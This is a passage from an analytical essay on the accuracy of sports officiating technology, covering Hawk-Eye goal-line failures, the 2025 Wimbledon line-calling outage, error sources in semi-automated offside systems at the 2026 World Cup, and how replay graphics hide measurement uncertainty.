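In its apology for Villa Park, Hawk-Eye reported one failure in over 9,000 matches. Even 9,000 matches without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 3,000. If every match carries the same small chance *p* of a failure, the chance of *n* matches without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 1 in 3,000 and *n* is 9,000. Dividing three by the number of matches gives approximately the same limit. The Premier League plays 380 matches a season, so a rate of 1 in 3,000 would mean a failure roughly every eight seasons.

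The same method gives an upper limit for other records, with a larger number in place of three once there has been a failure:

| Record | Trials | Known failures | Upper limit on failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk-Eye before Villa Park | 9,000 matches | 0 | 1 in 3,000 matches |
| Hawk-Eye up to Huddersfield | 15,000 matches | 2 | 1 in 2,400 matches |
| GoalControl, 2014 World Cup tests | 2,400 test incidents | 0 | 1 in 800 incidents |
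| GoalControl, 2013 Confederations Cup | 68 goals | 0 | 1 in 23 goals |

The table covers only known missed goals, meaning those that somebody noticed, usually on a replay. Not every ground has many cameras, so the table may leave some out.

A bigger problem with counting matches is that most of them never test the system on a hard case. FIFA reported that GoalControl correctly indicated all 68 goals at the 2013 Confederations Cup, but also that no incident there had needed the technology.

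Goal-line technology is needed when a ball crosses the line and the officials cannot tell by themselves, so its failure rate should be measured over those cases. The Premier League began using Hawk-Eye in August 2013, and the system first decided a goal there on 18 January 2014, after more than 200 matches. If that wait was typical, 9,000 matches would include about 45 goals that depended on the system. One miss in addition to those 45 gives a failure rate of about 2%, and the true rate could be as high as 10%. These estimates rest on a single wait, so they could easily be several times too high or too low, but they are still far above 1 in 9,000. They also include many balls that the cameras saw well. Only a few of the 45 would have been under a goalkeeper, as the ball was at Villa Park, so the failure rate for such balls is probably higher.

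Hawk-Eye could settle much of this by publishing how often, in real matches, fewer than two cameras had a view of the ball near the line. FIFA could also help by releasing the scores from Labosport's restricted-view tests. Michaelides cites more than 35,000 matches in the company's current case for the system but does not mention Villa Park or Huddersfield.

### Switched off at Wimbledon

The Next Web's *British-built Hawk-Eye software goes dark during Wimbledon match* (2025) explains that in tennis with live electronic calling, a recorded voice shouts "Out" when the ball is out, and when the ball is in there is no call and the players carry on. If the system stops working, the silence is therefore the same as when balls are landing in.

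On 6 July 2025, in the first year that Wimbledon played without line judges, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Sonay Kartal, of Britain, in the fourth round on Centre Court. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova had a point to win the game when Kartal hit a backhand long and the electronic line-calling system made no call. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play and made a telephone call. He then announced that the system had been unable to track the point and ordered a replay. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game. Pavlyuchenkova told Helwerth that they had stolen the game from her, though she went on to win the match.

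According to the BBC's *'Human error'*, the All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, first said that an operator had deactivated the system for that one point. Later that day it said that tracking had been off on part of the server's side of the court for a whole game, and that the system had missed three calls in that game. Helwerth had made two of them himself, unaware that anything was wrong. The ITF allows a Gold system one missed or incorrect live call in 12 hours.

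Under the rules, the chair umpire makes the call when the technology fails, and the players replay the point if the umpire cannot tell whether the ball was in. But an umpire has to know that the system has failed before using that rule. *Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova says she 'gets Jelena Ostapenko's point' after Wimbledon electronic line-calling* noted that it was unclear whether umpires at Wimbledon had any authority to overrule a system that was working. Nobody had told Helwerth whether the silence meant that the ball was in, a call the umpire may have had no power to change, or that the system was off, which left the call to the umpire.

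Even after the telephone call, replaying the point may have been the wrong decision. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth admitted after the match that he had seen the ball out. If so, the rule required an "out" call, and she should have won the game. The former champion Pat Cash, commentating for the BBC, found it "mind-boggling" that the umpire had not called it.

The club said it still had full confidence in the accuracy of the tracking. The incident doesn't contradict this, because the tracking was switched off at the time. The club also changed the system so that operators can no longer turn off the tracking by hand, as Front Office Sports' *Wimbledon's Rollout of Automated Line Judges Has Been Rocky* (2025) reported. This removes one cause of silence, but the umpire will again hear nothing if a cable or computer fails. The umpire may not know that the tracking has stopped unless a light or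 an on-screen message shows whether it is running.

### Mistakes by the people who run the systems

Operators can also produce a wrong reading, which is harder to spot than a missing one. During the 2010–11 Ashes, the cricket series between Australia and England, the broadcaster Channel Nine used the Virtual Eye tracking system. Paul Hawkins of its rival Hawk-Eye complained about one delivery in an open letter to the International Cricket Council. Virtual Eye admitted an operator error in its *Response to Hawkins Open Letter* (2010) and published a corrected point of impact and ball track. The correction did not change the outcome, but the original graphic had shown the wrong message.

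Virtual Eye's reply also showed how much of a seemingly automatic process people do by hand. Its operators chose the point where the ball hit the batter from pictures taken at 230 frames a second. Hawkins had said that Hawk-Eye did this without an operator. In response, Virtual Eye quoted Hawk-Eye's technical notes, which described fine-tuning the same point by hand because the automatic estimate was only accurate to the nearest frame.

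In Gaelic football, a ball that goes over the crossbar and between the posts scores a point. Hawk-Eye wrongly disallowed a clear point for Galway in the 2022 All-Ireland semi-final. The Gaelic Athletic Association suspended the system, according to The Next Web. As in Angers four years earlier, the officials received a definite answer, so there was no missing signal to warn them.

Virtual Eye wanted the third umpire, who reviews decisions on video, to be able to overrule the technology whenever something did not look right, and it did not claim that it would never make another mistake.

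## Semi-automated offside: errors in position and in time

Virtual Eye's operators had to pick by hand the moment when a cricket ball struck the batter. An offside check in football depends on a similar choice, the moment when the ball is kicked, which is harder to get right because the players keep running.

Officials have to compare the positions of two moving players at the instant a third, perhaps 40 m away, plays the ball. An error in either position or in the timing can change the call.

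Assistant referees, who run along the touchline, find offside difficult to judge. *Soccer Offside Judgments in Laypersons with Different Types of Static Displays* gives error rates of 26.2% for the 2002 World Cup and 17.5% for 165 Premier League matches in 2007–08. One explanation is that the attacker keeps running while assistants shift their gaze from the passer, so they see the attacker further forward than at the kick and flag some players who were onside. Most studies find more wrong flags than missed offsides, although the Premier League study found the opposite.

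Assistant referees also make errors when they stand slightly out of line with the offside line. *Evaluating erroneous offside calls in soccer* analysed 355 offside flags from the 2010–11 Bundesliga season and found that the assistant was on average 0.79 m from the line. If the defender is 20 m from an assistant standing that far off the line and the attacker is 30 m away, an attacker who looks level is really about 40 cm ahead of or behind the defender.

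### Lines drawn by hand

When the Premier League introduced video assistant referees (VARs) in 2019, the VAR judged offside by stopping the broadcast footage at the kick and drawing a line across the pitch level with the defender. If a shoulder or knee was the part that counted, the VAR dropped a vertical line from it to the grass. According to Harry Collins's draft working paper *This is not a penalty!* (2020), the league stressed that these lines were one pixel thick.

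A thin offside line can still be in the wrong place. In research between 2016 and 2019, FIFA found that the most common sources of error were the shape of the pitch, distortion from the camera angle, players blocking the view of one another, and the difficulty of tracking individual body parts.

Many pitches slope gently from the middle to the sides to drain rain, and an error in the modelled height of the turf causes an error in position, as it does on a tennis court. If the turf under a defender is 2 cm higher than in the software's model, a camera looking down at 15 degrees will place the defender about 7.5 cm too far along its line of sight. This doesn't affect the offside measurement if the camera looks straight along the offside line, because the error runs along the line too. If the camera's view is 30 degrees away from the line, half the error, nearly 4 cm, is at right angles to the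 line and affects the measurement. The same height error under both players would cancel out, but they often stand at different points on the slope.

The offside line must also be parallel to the goal line. Testers checked this in the early assessments that Dunn and Allen (2020) described at a FIFA symposium. A line that is off by a tenth of a degree will be 3.5 cm out of place after crossing 20 m of pitch.

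### Twenty centimetres between pictures

Choosing the wrong picture can cause a larger error than any of these. The league's broadcast cameras ran at 50 pictures a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. If an attacker sprints forward at 7 m/s while the defender steps up at 3 m/s, the gap between them changes at 10 m/s, or 20 cm from one picture to the next. The kick nearly always falls between two pictures. The nearer one is at most 10 milliseconds away, so the measured gap can be wrong by up to 10 cm, and by 5 cm on average.

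| Readings per second | Change in the gap between readings, at 5 m/s | At 10 m/s | At 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (pictures on a home television) | 20 cm | 40 cm | 60 cm |
| 50 (broadcast cameras) | 10 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm |
| 500 (ball sensor) | 1 cm | 2 cm | 3 cm |

Collins put the error higher, "in the region of a foot", and wrongly wrote that a fast footballer can run a foot or more in a fiftieth of a second. That would take about 15 m/s, and even the fastest sprinters peak at a little over 12 m/s. Two players running in opposite directions could reach a relative speed of 15 m/s, but rarely. His draft also quotes more realistic press estimates of 7 inches and 13 cm, which match the change in distance between two players from one picture to the next at relative speeds of about 9 m/s and 6.5 m/s.

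Collins was still right that the timing error could be larger than the margins the VAR was ruling on. His example, from a match between Norwich City and Crystal Palace, used two consecutive pictures from his television, a twenty-fifth of a second apart. A Palace player was clearly offside in the first, but his position was debatable in the second. The VAR chose the second moment when overturning the flag and giving the goal.

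The VAR's choice of picture also affects the error. The law counts the first moment of contact, so an official who takes the first picture showing the foot on the ball will always be late, by up to 20 milliseconds. An attacker running towards goal at 10 m/s will therefore always appear too far forward, by 10 cm on average. Taking whichever picture is nearer to the first contact removes this bias, but the official then has to judge a moment that no picture shows. A foot stays on the ball for only about 10 milliseconds, so roughly half of all kicks leave no picture of the contact.

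On the opening weekend of the 2019–20 season, the VAR ruled Raheem Sterling of Manchester City offside by 2.4 cm. The Daily Mail, quoted by Collins, put the margin of error at 13 cm. Assume that Sterling moved that far relative to the defender between consecutive frames, that timing was the only source of error, and that there was no other reason to think he was onside or offside. The chance that he was really onside is then about 32% if the VAR used the frame nearest the start of contact, and about 82% if it used the first frame after contact began.

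The University of Bath's *Motion capture reveals why VAR in football struggles with offside decisions* describes an experiment in which Pooya Soltani recorded a pass with motion-capture cameras and asked people to mark the kick on video played at normal speed. On average they marked it 132 milliseconds late. In that time, the gap between an attacker and a defender with a relative speed of 10 m/s can change by 1.3 m. A VAR stepping through the video frame by frame should be far more accurate, but may well also mark the kick late.

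### Body points and a sensor in the ball

Semi-automated offside technology chooses the moment and places the line for the VAR. Its software estimates the positions of set points on each player's body. An earlier FIFA trial used 18 points and ten dedicated cameras, and FIFA had raised the number of points to 29 by the 2022 World Cup. The 2026 World Cup system had 16 cameras and still recorded positions 50 times a second, according to Refereeing World's *Advanced SAOT at World Cup 2026* (2026), which reproduces FIFA's description.

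The software alerts the video officials whenever an attacker who was offside at the kick receives the ball. FIFA explained in 2022 that the officials check the kick point and the line by hand before telling the referee. FIFA then shows the public an animation built from the same data.

The new cameras took no more pictures a second than broadcast cameras, so the improvement in timing came from the ball. The 2022 World Cup ball held a motion sensor that sent data 500 times a second, according to FIFA's *Semi-automated offside technology*. If two players are moving at 10 m/s relative to each other, the gap between them changes by 2 cm between readings, so using the reading nearest the kick puts the gap out by at most 1 cm. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation, so it is good at detecting when something hits the ball, but the cameras mainly locate the ball. Ingenia's *Football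 by numbers* (2026) incorrectly describes the 2026 ball's sensor as recording its position in space.

The software therefore knows the time of the kick to within 2 milliseconds, but the players' positions only every 20. The natural solution is to interpolate. If the sensor registers a kick 7 milliseconds after one picture, the software can place each body point 7/20 of the way from its position in that picture to its position in the next. This assumes that the point moved at a constant speed. If it was accelerating, the largest possible error is:

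error = *aT*² ÷ 8

Here *a* is the acceleration and *T* is the time between pictures. A runner's trunk might accelerate at 5 m/s², which gives an error of a quarter of a millimetre. A sprinter's foot goes from a standstill on the ground to nearly 20 m/s in about a tenth of a second, an acceleration of around 200 m/s², so the error can reach 1 cm. This matters because feet often decide offside calls, but it is much smaller than the old timing error.

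The clocks in the ball and the cameras must also be synchronized. If the ball's clock were 5 milliseconds behind, every gap changing at 10 m/s would be wrong by 5 cm in the same direction, and the extra readings would not reveal the error.

### What is left once the timing is right

The error in an offside margin combines the errors in both players' positions with the error in time. If the three are independent, the standard deviation of the margin is:

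σ = √(σ_A² + σ_D² + *v*²σ_T²)

The first two terms are the standard deviations for the attacker and the defender, *v* is their relative speed, and σ_T is the standard deviation of the timing error. σ_T is about 5.8 milliseconds when timing is to the nearest of 50 pictures a second, and about 0.6 milliseconds when it is to the nearest of 500 readings a second.

FIFA's description of the system gives no error for the body points. Suppose it is 2 cm for each player and the relative speed is 10 m/s. The standard deviation of the margin is then 6.4 cm with hand-drawn lines, which is generous to them because it assumes that a person marks a shoulder as accurately as the software does. With the ball sensor it falls to 2.9 cm, and almost all of what remains comes from the body points. A sensor that was ten times faster would make no noticeable difference. The chance that a call is wrong, by the same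 method as for tennis, is:

| Measured margin | Hand-drawn lines, 2 cm body error | Ball sensor, 2 cm body error | Ball sensor, 4 cm body error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 38% | 24% | 36% |
| 5 cm | 22% | 4% | 19% |
| 10 cm | 6% | 0.03% | 4% |

If the body error is 4 cm, the ball sensor barely helps with the closest calls. If some errors shift both players in the same way, they cancel, and these figures are too pessimistic.

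Offside depends on the outer surface of the body, which a skeleton of tracked body points doesn't include, so the software has to add the toe of the boot or the curve of the back to the nearest points. Until 2026 it had no measurements of individual players to do this with. For the 2026 World Cup, Lenovo scanned all 1,248 players, and FIFA used the scans for replays and for measurements in player tracking. The Premier League's supplier, Genius Sports, instead fits a mesh of thousands of surface points to each player.

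A body scan gives the software the length of a player's foot or how far the shoulder extends beyond the joint. It does not show exactly where the joint was at the moment of the kick, and if a defender hides the attacker's shoulder, the system still has to estimate its position. The end of the shoulder is even harder to locate, because the law puts it level with the bottom of the armpit, which has no joint, is usually under a loose shirt, and moves when the player raises an arm. No camera can settle where the arm begins, because two people who agreed exactly on the player's pose could still disagree about it by a centimetre or two.

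Identifying the kick is similarly difficult. The sensor can time a clean strike very precisely, but a player may also brush the ball or take several touches before passing. Each touch by a team-mate sets a new moment for judging offside, so officials have to know whether each apparent contact was real.

In the round of 32 at the 2026 World Cup, Joško Gvardiol scored in added time to make it 2–2 between Croatia and Portugal. IANS's *FIFA clarify why was Croatia's late equaliser disallowed against Portugal in Rd-of-32* (2026) reported that the VAR disallowed the goal because the sensor had registered a faint touch by Igor Matanović in the build-up. Nobody could see the touch, even on the replay. FIFA told reporters that the sensors could detect "any slight contact", according to AsiaOne's *What to know about new rules and technology* (2026). FIFA may well have been right, but the video could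 neither confirm nor refute this touch, so to judge the decision, Croatia needed to know how often the sensor registers a touch that never happened.

### What FIFA tests

FIFA's *Testing criteria for semi-automated offside technology systems* lists four components to test: the accuracy of the automatic offside lines, the ball tracking and kick detection, the tracking of players' body points, and the alert. Each provider must then pass a final offline trial hosted by a competition organiser and led by FIFA.

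A provider of virtual offside lines (VOL) has to pass tests at two stadiums, because a system that copes with one pitch's slope and camera positions may not cope with another's. According to FIFA's *VOL testing process*, one set of tests uses flat markers all over the pitch, seen from wide camera angles. The other uses a marker hanging in the air to stand in for a shoulder or knee, and the system has to locate it from several cameras. In early tests, Labosport and Sheffield Hallam University surveyed a whole pitch to the millimetre and placed more than 100 reference points on it. They gave providers limited time to rule on each simulated offside.

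Testers also need a more precise clock than the system they are testing. Dunn (2021), a sports engineer at Sheffield Hallam, filmed kicks with high-speed cameras beside a panel of lights that marked thousandths of a second, to match the true moment of each kick to a broadcast picture. A player running at 10 m/s moves 1 cm in a thousandth of a second. Positions were harder to measure, because even in this purpose-built test, body markers were visible in only 71% to 77% of the paired images.

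FIFA (2026) issued its current test manual in February. The manual has separate tests for placing a line from flat markers, from equipment and from real players, along with tests of body and ball tracking and a "logic and match" test. Makers of semi-automated systems aim for the higher of two certification marks, FIFA Quality Pro.

The size of the permitted error is harder to find than the list of tests. On its web page, FIFA says that testers judge whether a line falls within "a predefined set of tolerances". It adds that the measurement error is known and was taken into account when it set the requirements, but it gives no figure in centimetres. The ITF publishes its 5 mm and 10 mm limits for tennis, so anyone can work out how large an error a passing system might make. *TRACAB's semi-automated offside technology awarded FIFA certification*, the Swedish tracking company's announcement in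 fcbusiness, called the results "best-in-class" but did not give the errors.

FIFA also has a commercial interest in the technology. The logic of the 2026 system came from the Football Technology Centre, a joint venture between FIFA and Hawk-Eye. Independent institutes run the tests, but FIFA sets the pass mark. FIFA could easily address the obvious suspicion of bias by publishing the tolerances.

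### The 10 cm alert

Since VAR arrived, assistant referees have been told to keep the flag down when a possibly offside attacker has an immediate chance to score, in case the flag stops a valid goal. Play then continues for several seconds, and players sometimes get hurt in moves that are later ruled offside. In May 2025 Taiwo Awoniyi of Nottingham Forest collided with a post in a move that should already have been stopped for offside, and doctors put him in an induced coma, TNT Sports reported.

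FIFA's remedy at the 2026 World Cup was a 10 cm alert that assistants heard through an earpiece. The threshold was 50 cm in trials at the Club World Cup and the Intercontinental Cup, according to Complete Sports' *FIFA to use new VAR technology at 2026 World Cup* (2026), which relied on BBC reporting. TNT Sports dates the 50 cm alert to the 2022 World Cup, but this is probably a mistake, because the 2022 system sent its information to the VAR, according to FIFA's *Faster offside decisions, more stable referee body cams and more analysis opportunities* (2026). The assistant still decides whether to raise the flag, and may keep it down if the system seems to have malfunctioned.

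The 10 cm figure is the threshold for interrupting play, not the system's error, but it gives some indication of that error. A wrong alert stops an attack that cannot be restored, whereas a missing alert only wastes time, because the VAR will check the goal anyway. A cautious rule-maker would therefore set the threshold well above the likely error. On the rough figures above, a player measured at exactly 10 cm offside would really be onside about once in 3,700 cases if the body error is 2 cm, but once in 25 if it is 4 cm. The reduction of the threshold from 50 cm suggests that FIFA believes the body error is closer to 2 cm.

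When the margin is below 10 cm, the VAR decides using the same measurements, and in most competitions a player 1 cm ahead is offside. The Premier League allows the attacker a 5 cm tolerance, according to a BBC explanation quoted in Briefly's *Why VAR offside images are not always what they seem*.

### The 2026 World Cup and the Premier League

Clear offside calls came quickly at the World Cup, and BBC News' *Was this offside?* (2026) described FIFA as largely very quick with offside decisions. Spectators can judge the speed of a decision but not its accuracy, because nobody films a match with a better system and compares the results afterwards. Reuters, in Channel Africa's *FIFA's embrace of technology backfires in controversy-riven World Cup*, reported that technology was at the heart of every major controversy, but many of these concerned fouls and cards. Germany and Egypt, for example,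 both had goals disallowed for fouls that the VAR had spotted.

On 13 June, Switzerland won a penalty against Qatar when goalkeeper Mahmoud Abunada brought down Remo Freuler. Breel Embolo scored it, and the match ended 1–1. Many viewers thought Freuler had been offside, but the offside system's usual animation never appeared. More than four hours later, FIFA blamed "a brief technical outage" and released two still images with lines on them. BBC News found the images unconvincing. The former England defender Gary Neville, working for ITV, had already complained on air that FIFA was keeping the evidence to itself.

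FIFA said that only the production of the graphic had failed, and that the VAR had followed the normal procedure and found no offside. If so, the missing animation doesn't make the call any less reliable. But FIFA's statement referred to "the lines used by the VAR" without explaining where they came from. BBC News points out that domestic leagues with the same kind of technology draw lines by hand when it fails, which can happen because players are too close together or there is ticker tape on the pitch. Freuler's margin appeared to be under 10 cm. A line based on the ball sensor could probably settle a margin of 8 cm, but a line drawn by hand on a broadcast picture might not, since the timing error alone can reach 10 cm. Viewers could not tell from the still images which kind of line they were seeing.

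In the Manchester derby on 13 September 2026, the assistant flagged Erling Haaland offside after he scored for Manchester City from Gvardiol's cross, and the VAR found that he had been just onside. But his team-mate Enzo Fernández, who was clearly offside, had dived at the same cross and missed it. The sensor in the ball registered no touch, and the replay showed none, according to Defector's *The Premier League Has Its First VAR Disaster Of The Season* (2026). The trouble was not with the measurement. Officials also have instructions to look for faint touches that the sensor might miss, which is hard to reconcile with FIFA's confidence about "any slight contact".

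A player can commit an offside offence without touching the ball, for instance by clearly trying to play it in a way that affects an opponent. Defector thought Fernández had definitely affected the defender marking him and probably the goalkeeper too. The VAR recommended the goal without sending the referee, Michael Oliver, to the pitch-side monitor to judge this for himself. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Premier League Manchester Derby Offside Error* that the league's Key Match Incidents Panel later ruled that the VAR's intervention was wrong.

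## What the replay graphics show and leave out

Gary Neville wanted to see the missing Freuler animation because he thought it would settle the matter. BBC News reported that he told viewers Freuler was offside in his eyes "until they prove to me different". But the animation could not have shown whether the decision was correct. According to FIFA's account of the system, reproduced by Refereeing World, the software generates the animation after the officials have confirmed the decision, using the same positional data. If the software had placed Freuler's shoulder 5 cm too far back, the animation would have had the same error from every angle.

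The replay graphics in tennis and cricket illustrate a decision, but viewers can't use them to check it, because the graphics reproduce any error in the measurement. A viewer who compares the graphic with film may spot a large mistake, but not one of a few millimetres.

### The mark beside the line

In tennis, the software computes the ball's path, its bounce point and the patch of court it touched. The television replay shows a ball flying in a smooth curve over a virtual court, then zooms in on a dark oval beside a white line and displays the word "IN" or "OUT".

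The replay shows the ball's flight as a smooth path, which hides the gaps between the cameras' pictures. The 2003 software inserted a dummy track after a half-volley, and the engineers who wrote it explained that this gave the visualisation software an unbroken set of tracks. Part of the flight that viewers saw was therefore added to keep the animation continuous.

Zooming in makes tiny distances look important. On a picture 1,920 pixels wide that shows the whole length of the court, each pixel covers about 12 mm, so a 1 mm overlap would be invisible. If the picture zooms in on 40 cm of court, the overlap becomes about five pixels wide, but the estimate of the ball's position is no more accurate. With a mean error of 3.6 mm, the 95% range for the ball's position would be a band about 86 pixels wide on the zoomed picture.

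The oval also has a sharp edge, and the graphic doesn't always place the oval where the system measured it. Paul Hawkins, Hawk-Eye's founder, said in remarks reported by Wisden that the system occasionally measures a ball as 0 mm in, which counts as in. The graphic then moves the mark so that the ball appears 1 mm in and viewers can see the overlap. He called this "just a presentation thing", and it doesn't change the call. But a ball measured at 0 mm is as likely to be out as in, so the graphic shows a clear answer when the measurement is least conclusive.

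### The path through the pad

Cricket's lbw graphic joins the tracked and projected parts of the ball's flight into a single path that runs through where the batter's leg was and on to the stumps. Collins and Evans recalled that for years commentators described what was on the screen as if it were exactly what would have happened.

The projected part is less certain than the measured part, and it becomes more uncertain with every metre. Suppose the software drew a straight line through two measured positions of the ball after the bounce, a distance *L* apart, and extended it by a distance *D*. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, then:

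error at the stumps = σ × √((1 + *D*/*L*)² + (*D*/*L*)²)

Suppose the software predicts the ball's path by drawing a straight line through two measured positions, each with an error of σ. If the cameras tracked 2 m of flight after the bounce and the ball had 2 m left to travel, the error at the stumps is 2.2σ. If they tracked only half a metre, with the same distance left, the error is 6.4σ. Real software uses more positions, which reduces the error, but the error still grows in much the same way when the cameras track less of the flight.

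A drawing that showed the uncertainty in the ball's predicted path would widen towards the stumps. Collins and Evans pointed to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts as a model, which the Bank draws as a fan that widens further into the future. The cricket graphic instead ends with a solid ball hitting or missing a solid stump. *DRS 2026* (2026), the England and Wales Cricket Board's rules for its Decision Review System, reduces the final result to a red light for out or a green light for not out.

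### Scanned bodies

Football's 2026 offside animation used tracked body points to show lifelike figures of the players, with their own faces, frozen beside the offside line. According to FIFA's *New innovations developed with Technology Partner Lenovo shine* (2026), the photographic elements of the scans made the decisions "more realistic and easier to understand".

The figure looks realistic because of a scan taken before the tournament, so the detail in the face and kit doesn't show how accurately the system located the player's shoulder when the ball was kicked. Collins and Evans warned in 2008 that simulations would soon look as rich as live television, and that viewers would then be unable to tell the two apart by picture quality.

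FIFA also shows the animation when there is no doubt about the decision. BBC News noted that one quickly appeared for Ismael Saibari's goal for Morocco against Brazil, which nobody seriously thought was offside. Viewers therefore see the same kind of picture whether the margin is a metre or a centimetre.

Viewers can easily read too much precision into replay graphics. Herald Business (2026) reported that the technology was particularly effective on offside calls, with differences of as little as 1 mm. If the error for each player's body is 2 cm, a call made by a 1 mm margin would be wrong about 49% of the time. Karanasios, Upreti and Iannacci (2026), in *VAR was supposed to take the messy human element out of refereeing*, made the general point that deciding matches by the position of a toe assumes the measurements have no errors.

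### A line with no exact edge

Collins and Evans borrowed the term "micro-world" from artificial intelligence research to describe the setting of Hawk-Eye's replays. A micro-world is a simplified world inside a computer, where every object is exactly defined. The best-known example is a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that moved blocks around in response to typed commands. In Hawk-Eye's micro-world, the line is a perfect strip and the ball has a perfect surface, so the distance between them can be arbitrarily small and a ball can be in by 1 mm.

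The real line at Wimbledon is paint on grass, so its edge is not sharp to the millimetre, and the machine that paints it is unlikely to be accurate to a millimetre across the whole court. Collins and Evans concluded that "at Wimbledon there is no such thing as 'in by one millimeter'".

Better cameras would locate the ball more accurately, but they couldn't locate the exact edge of a painted line, because the paint has no exact edge. This affects only the closest calls. If the edge is ragged over 2 mm, a ball that lands 5 mm inside it is still in. The problem is also smaller on hard courts, where paint leaves a cleaner edge than on grass.

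Goal-line graphics can show even finer measurements than the tennis ones. On 3 January 2019 a Manchester City player cleared the ball from the goal line against Liverpool, and the system measured it as 11.2 mm short of a goal. In *Applying Philosophy to Refereeing and Umpiring Technology*, Collins called it "bizarre" to report a tenth of a millimetre when the lines were painted on grass and the goal frame could hardly hold its shape to within a centimetre. If the average error was 3.6 mm, the figure he quoted, and errors were normally distributed, the chance that the whole ball had crossed the line was less than 1%, so the call was probably right even though the last digit was meaningless.

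### From bails to reconstructions

Collins and Evans later ranked officiating devices by how much processing comes between the event and the viewer. Collins reprinted the ranking in his 2020 draft:

| Level | Examples | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cricket bails, golf cup, high-jump bar | The object itself |
| 2 | Photo-finish | A picture of the finish |
| 3 | Television replay | Film of the event |
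| 4 | Manipulated replay, Hot Spot, Snicko | Altered film, or a sensor's reading |
| 5 | Reconstructed-track devices | A drawing computed from measurements |

Hot Spot used infrared cameras to find the heat left where a cricket ball rubbed the bat, and Snicko used a microphone to pick up the sound. The offside lines that VARs drew by hand on broadcast pictures seem to belong at level 4, and the 2026 avatars at level 5. Football's offside checks therefore became less direct as their timing improved.

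The ranking measures directness, not accuracy. A television replay is at level 3, but it can make a skidding tennis ball look out when it was in, and a reconstruction may correctly show that it was in.

By 2020 Collins had come to think that openness could make up for a lack of directness. His example was cricket's snick detector, which tests whether the ball brushed the bat. Viewers see the sound trace beside the film, frame by frame, so they can judge the timing and shape of any spike. When South Africa's Dean Elgar challenged a catch in January 2020, the trace showed only a tiny spike. The commentators agreed that it was inconclusive, because his elbow might have hit his pad at the same moment, and the umpire's decision stood.

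The 2026 World Cup had a similar display, the "heartbeat" of the ball, which showed a trace from the sensor inside it. Smith reported in *How Croatia's World Cup equaliser against Portugal was ruled out by VAR* that officials showed the referee a spike in this trace, and that broadcasts also showed the trace to viewers. FIFA said the trace had "proven" the touch.

The heartbeat came up again in the quarter-final between England and Norway. Just before England's second goal in a 2–1 win, the Norwegian goalkeeper's long kick dropped suddenly, apparently after hitting an overhead cable. FIFA published the heartbeat, which had no peak, as evidence that the ball had not touched the cable. Fung (2026), in *Don't believe your eyes*, called this a "show trial" because by then FIFA could not have disallowed the goal, whatever the data showed.

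He was right about the timing, but the flat trace is still good evidence against a sharp collision, provided that it was complete and came from the right moment. Viewers had to take both on trust. A cable that took 10 m/s off the ball's speed in a fiftieth of a second would have decelerated it at about 50 times gravity, and a sensor that can register a faint header should have detected that.

### When the picture and the decision disagree

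In February 2024 England's Zak Crawley was given out lbw to India's Jasprit Bumrah in a Test match at Rajkot. Crawley asked for a review, and the graphic showed the ball just missing the top of leg stump, the stump nearest his legs, but the decision stood.

England's captain, Ben Stokes, asked the match referee, Jeff Crowe, for an explanation. Wisden reported that Stokes was told the system had calculated that the ball would hit the stump, and only the image was wrong. "I don't really understand what's gone on there," he said. InsideSport quoted an unnamed expert who said a malfunction in generating the graphic had made it differ slightly from the predicted path. The same article reported this as an error in the decision, which shows how easily people confuse a faulty graphic with a faulty decision.

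Earlier in the series, Hawkins said in the Sunday Times that there wasn't even a one per cent chance of an error, a remark ESPNcricinfo repeated. Two operators calibrate Hawk-Eye separately, and someone has to confirm that both paths hit the stumps in the same place before anything goes on air. This should catch an operator's mistake, but it might miss a fault in the cameras, which both operators share, or in how the software draws the final picture.

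The Rajkot error was small, and the official explanation is plausible. But viewers could not confirm the explanation, because they had seen only the graphic that was reportedly wrong. Hawk-Eye could have published the ball's computed position at the stumps.

An earlier case, in Ranchi in 2019, involved a much larger gap. According to *Australia captain retains faith in the adjudication system*, the film showed a ball to Australia's captain, Aaron Finch, bouncing in line with middle stump, but the graphic showed it bouncing in line with leg stump. The centres of the two stumps are nearly 10 cm apart. The on-field decision stood, and Australia lost their only review. The film gave viewers a reason to doubt the measurement, which the graphic alone cannot do.

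Replay footage can mislead too. After an lbw decision against Crawley in the Test before Rajkot, many viewers refused to believe the predicted path. The commentator Harsha Bhogle pointed out, in a post quoted by Wisden, that the first replay always comes from a camera slightly to the left of the line between the wickets, which makes the ball seem to slide towards leg.

### Drawing the doubt

In 2008, Collins and Evans proposed that the graphic could include a circle around the ball to show the range of error, or an oval if the error was larger along the ball's line of flight. It could also give a percentage, so that a commentator might say that Hawk-Eye gave only a 90% chance of the ball hitting the wicket and that the umpire should not have given the batter out. They wanted every simulation to carry a "health warning", perhaps required by law, to remind viewers that they were watching a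 calculation. They also wanted broadcasters to show the ordinary replay alongside the simulation. At the 2008 Australian Open, viewers saw only the reconstruction whenever Hawk-Eye decided a call.

Collins later suggested dropping the realistic grass as well. The ball would be a plain disc and the line a plain block, both with fuzzy edges.

A tennis call of 1 mm would then look quite different. At present, a sharp oval touches a sharp line under the word "IN". In the new version, a blurred oval would straddle the line's blurred outer edge, with a pale band extending 9 mm either side of the measured position. The caption would be something like this:

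> IN. Best estimate: 1 mm inside the line. Likely range: 8 mm outside to 10 mm inside. Chance the call is right: 59%.

These figures assume a mean error of 3.6 mm. With a mean error of 2.2 mm, the range would run from about 4 mm outside the line to 6 mm inside it, and the chance that the ball was in would be 64%. The call would be "IN" in both cases.

Most captions would show a chance of about 99% or higher that the call was correct, because most challenged balls land more than 10 mm from the line. Viewers would see a noticeably lower figure only when the ball landed closer than that.

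The health warning is the weakest of these ideas because it would be the same for a ball that was 10 cm in and one that was 1 mm in, so viewers would soon stop noticing it. The percentage is the most useful, but only if it is accurate. If Hawk-Eye used one average error for every shot, the percentage would probably overstate the certainty of a call on a fast drive and understate it on a lob. The company would need to know its errors for each kind of shot, and Collins and Evans found no public evidence that it did.

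### The case for a simple picture

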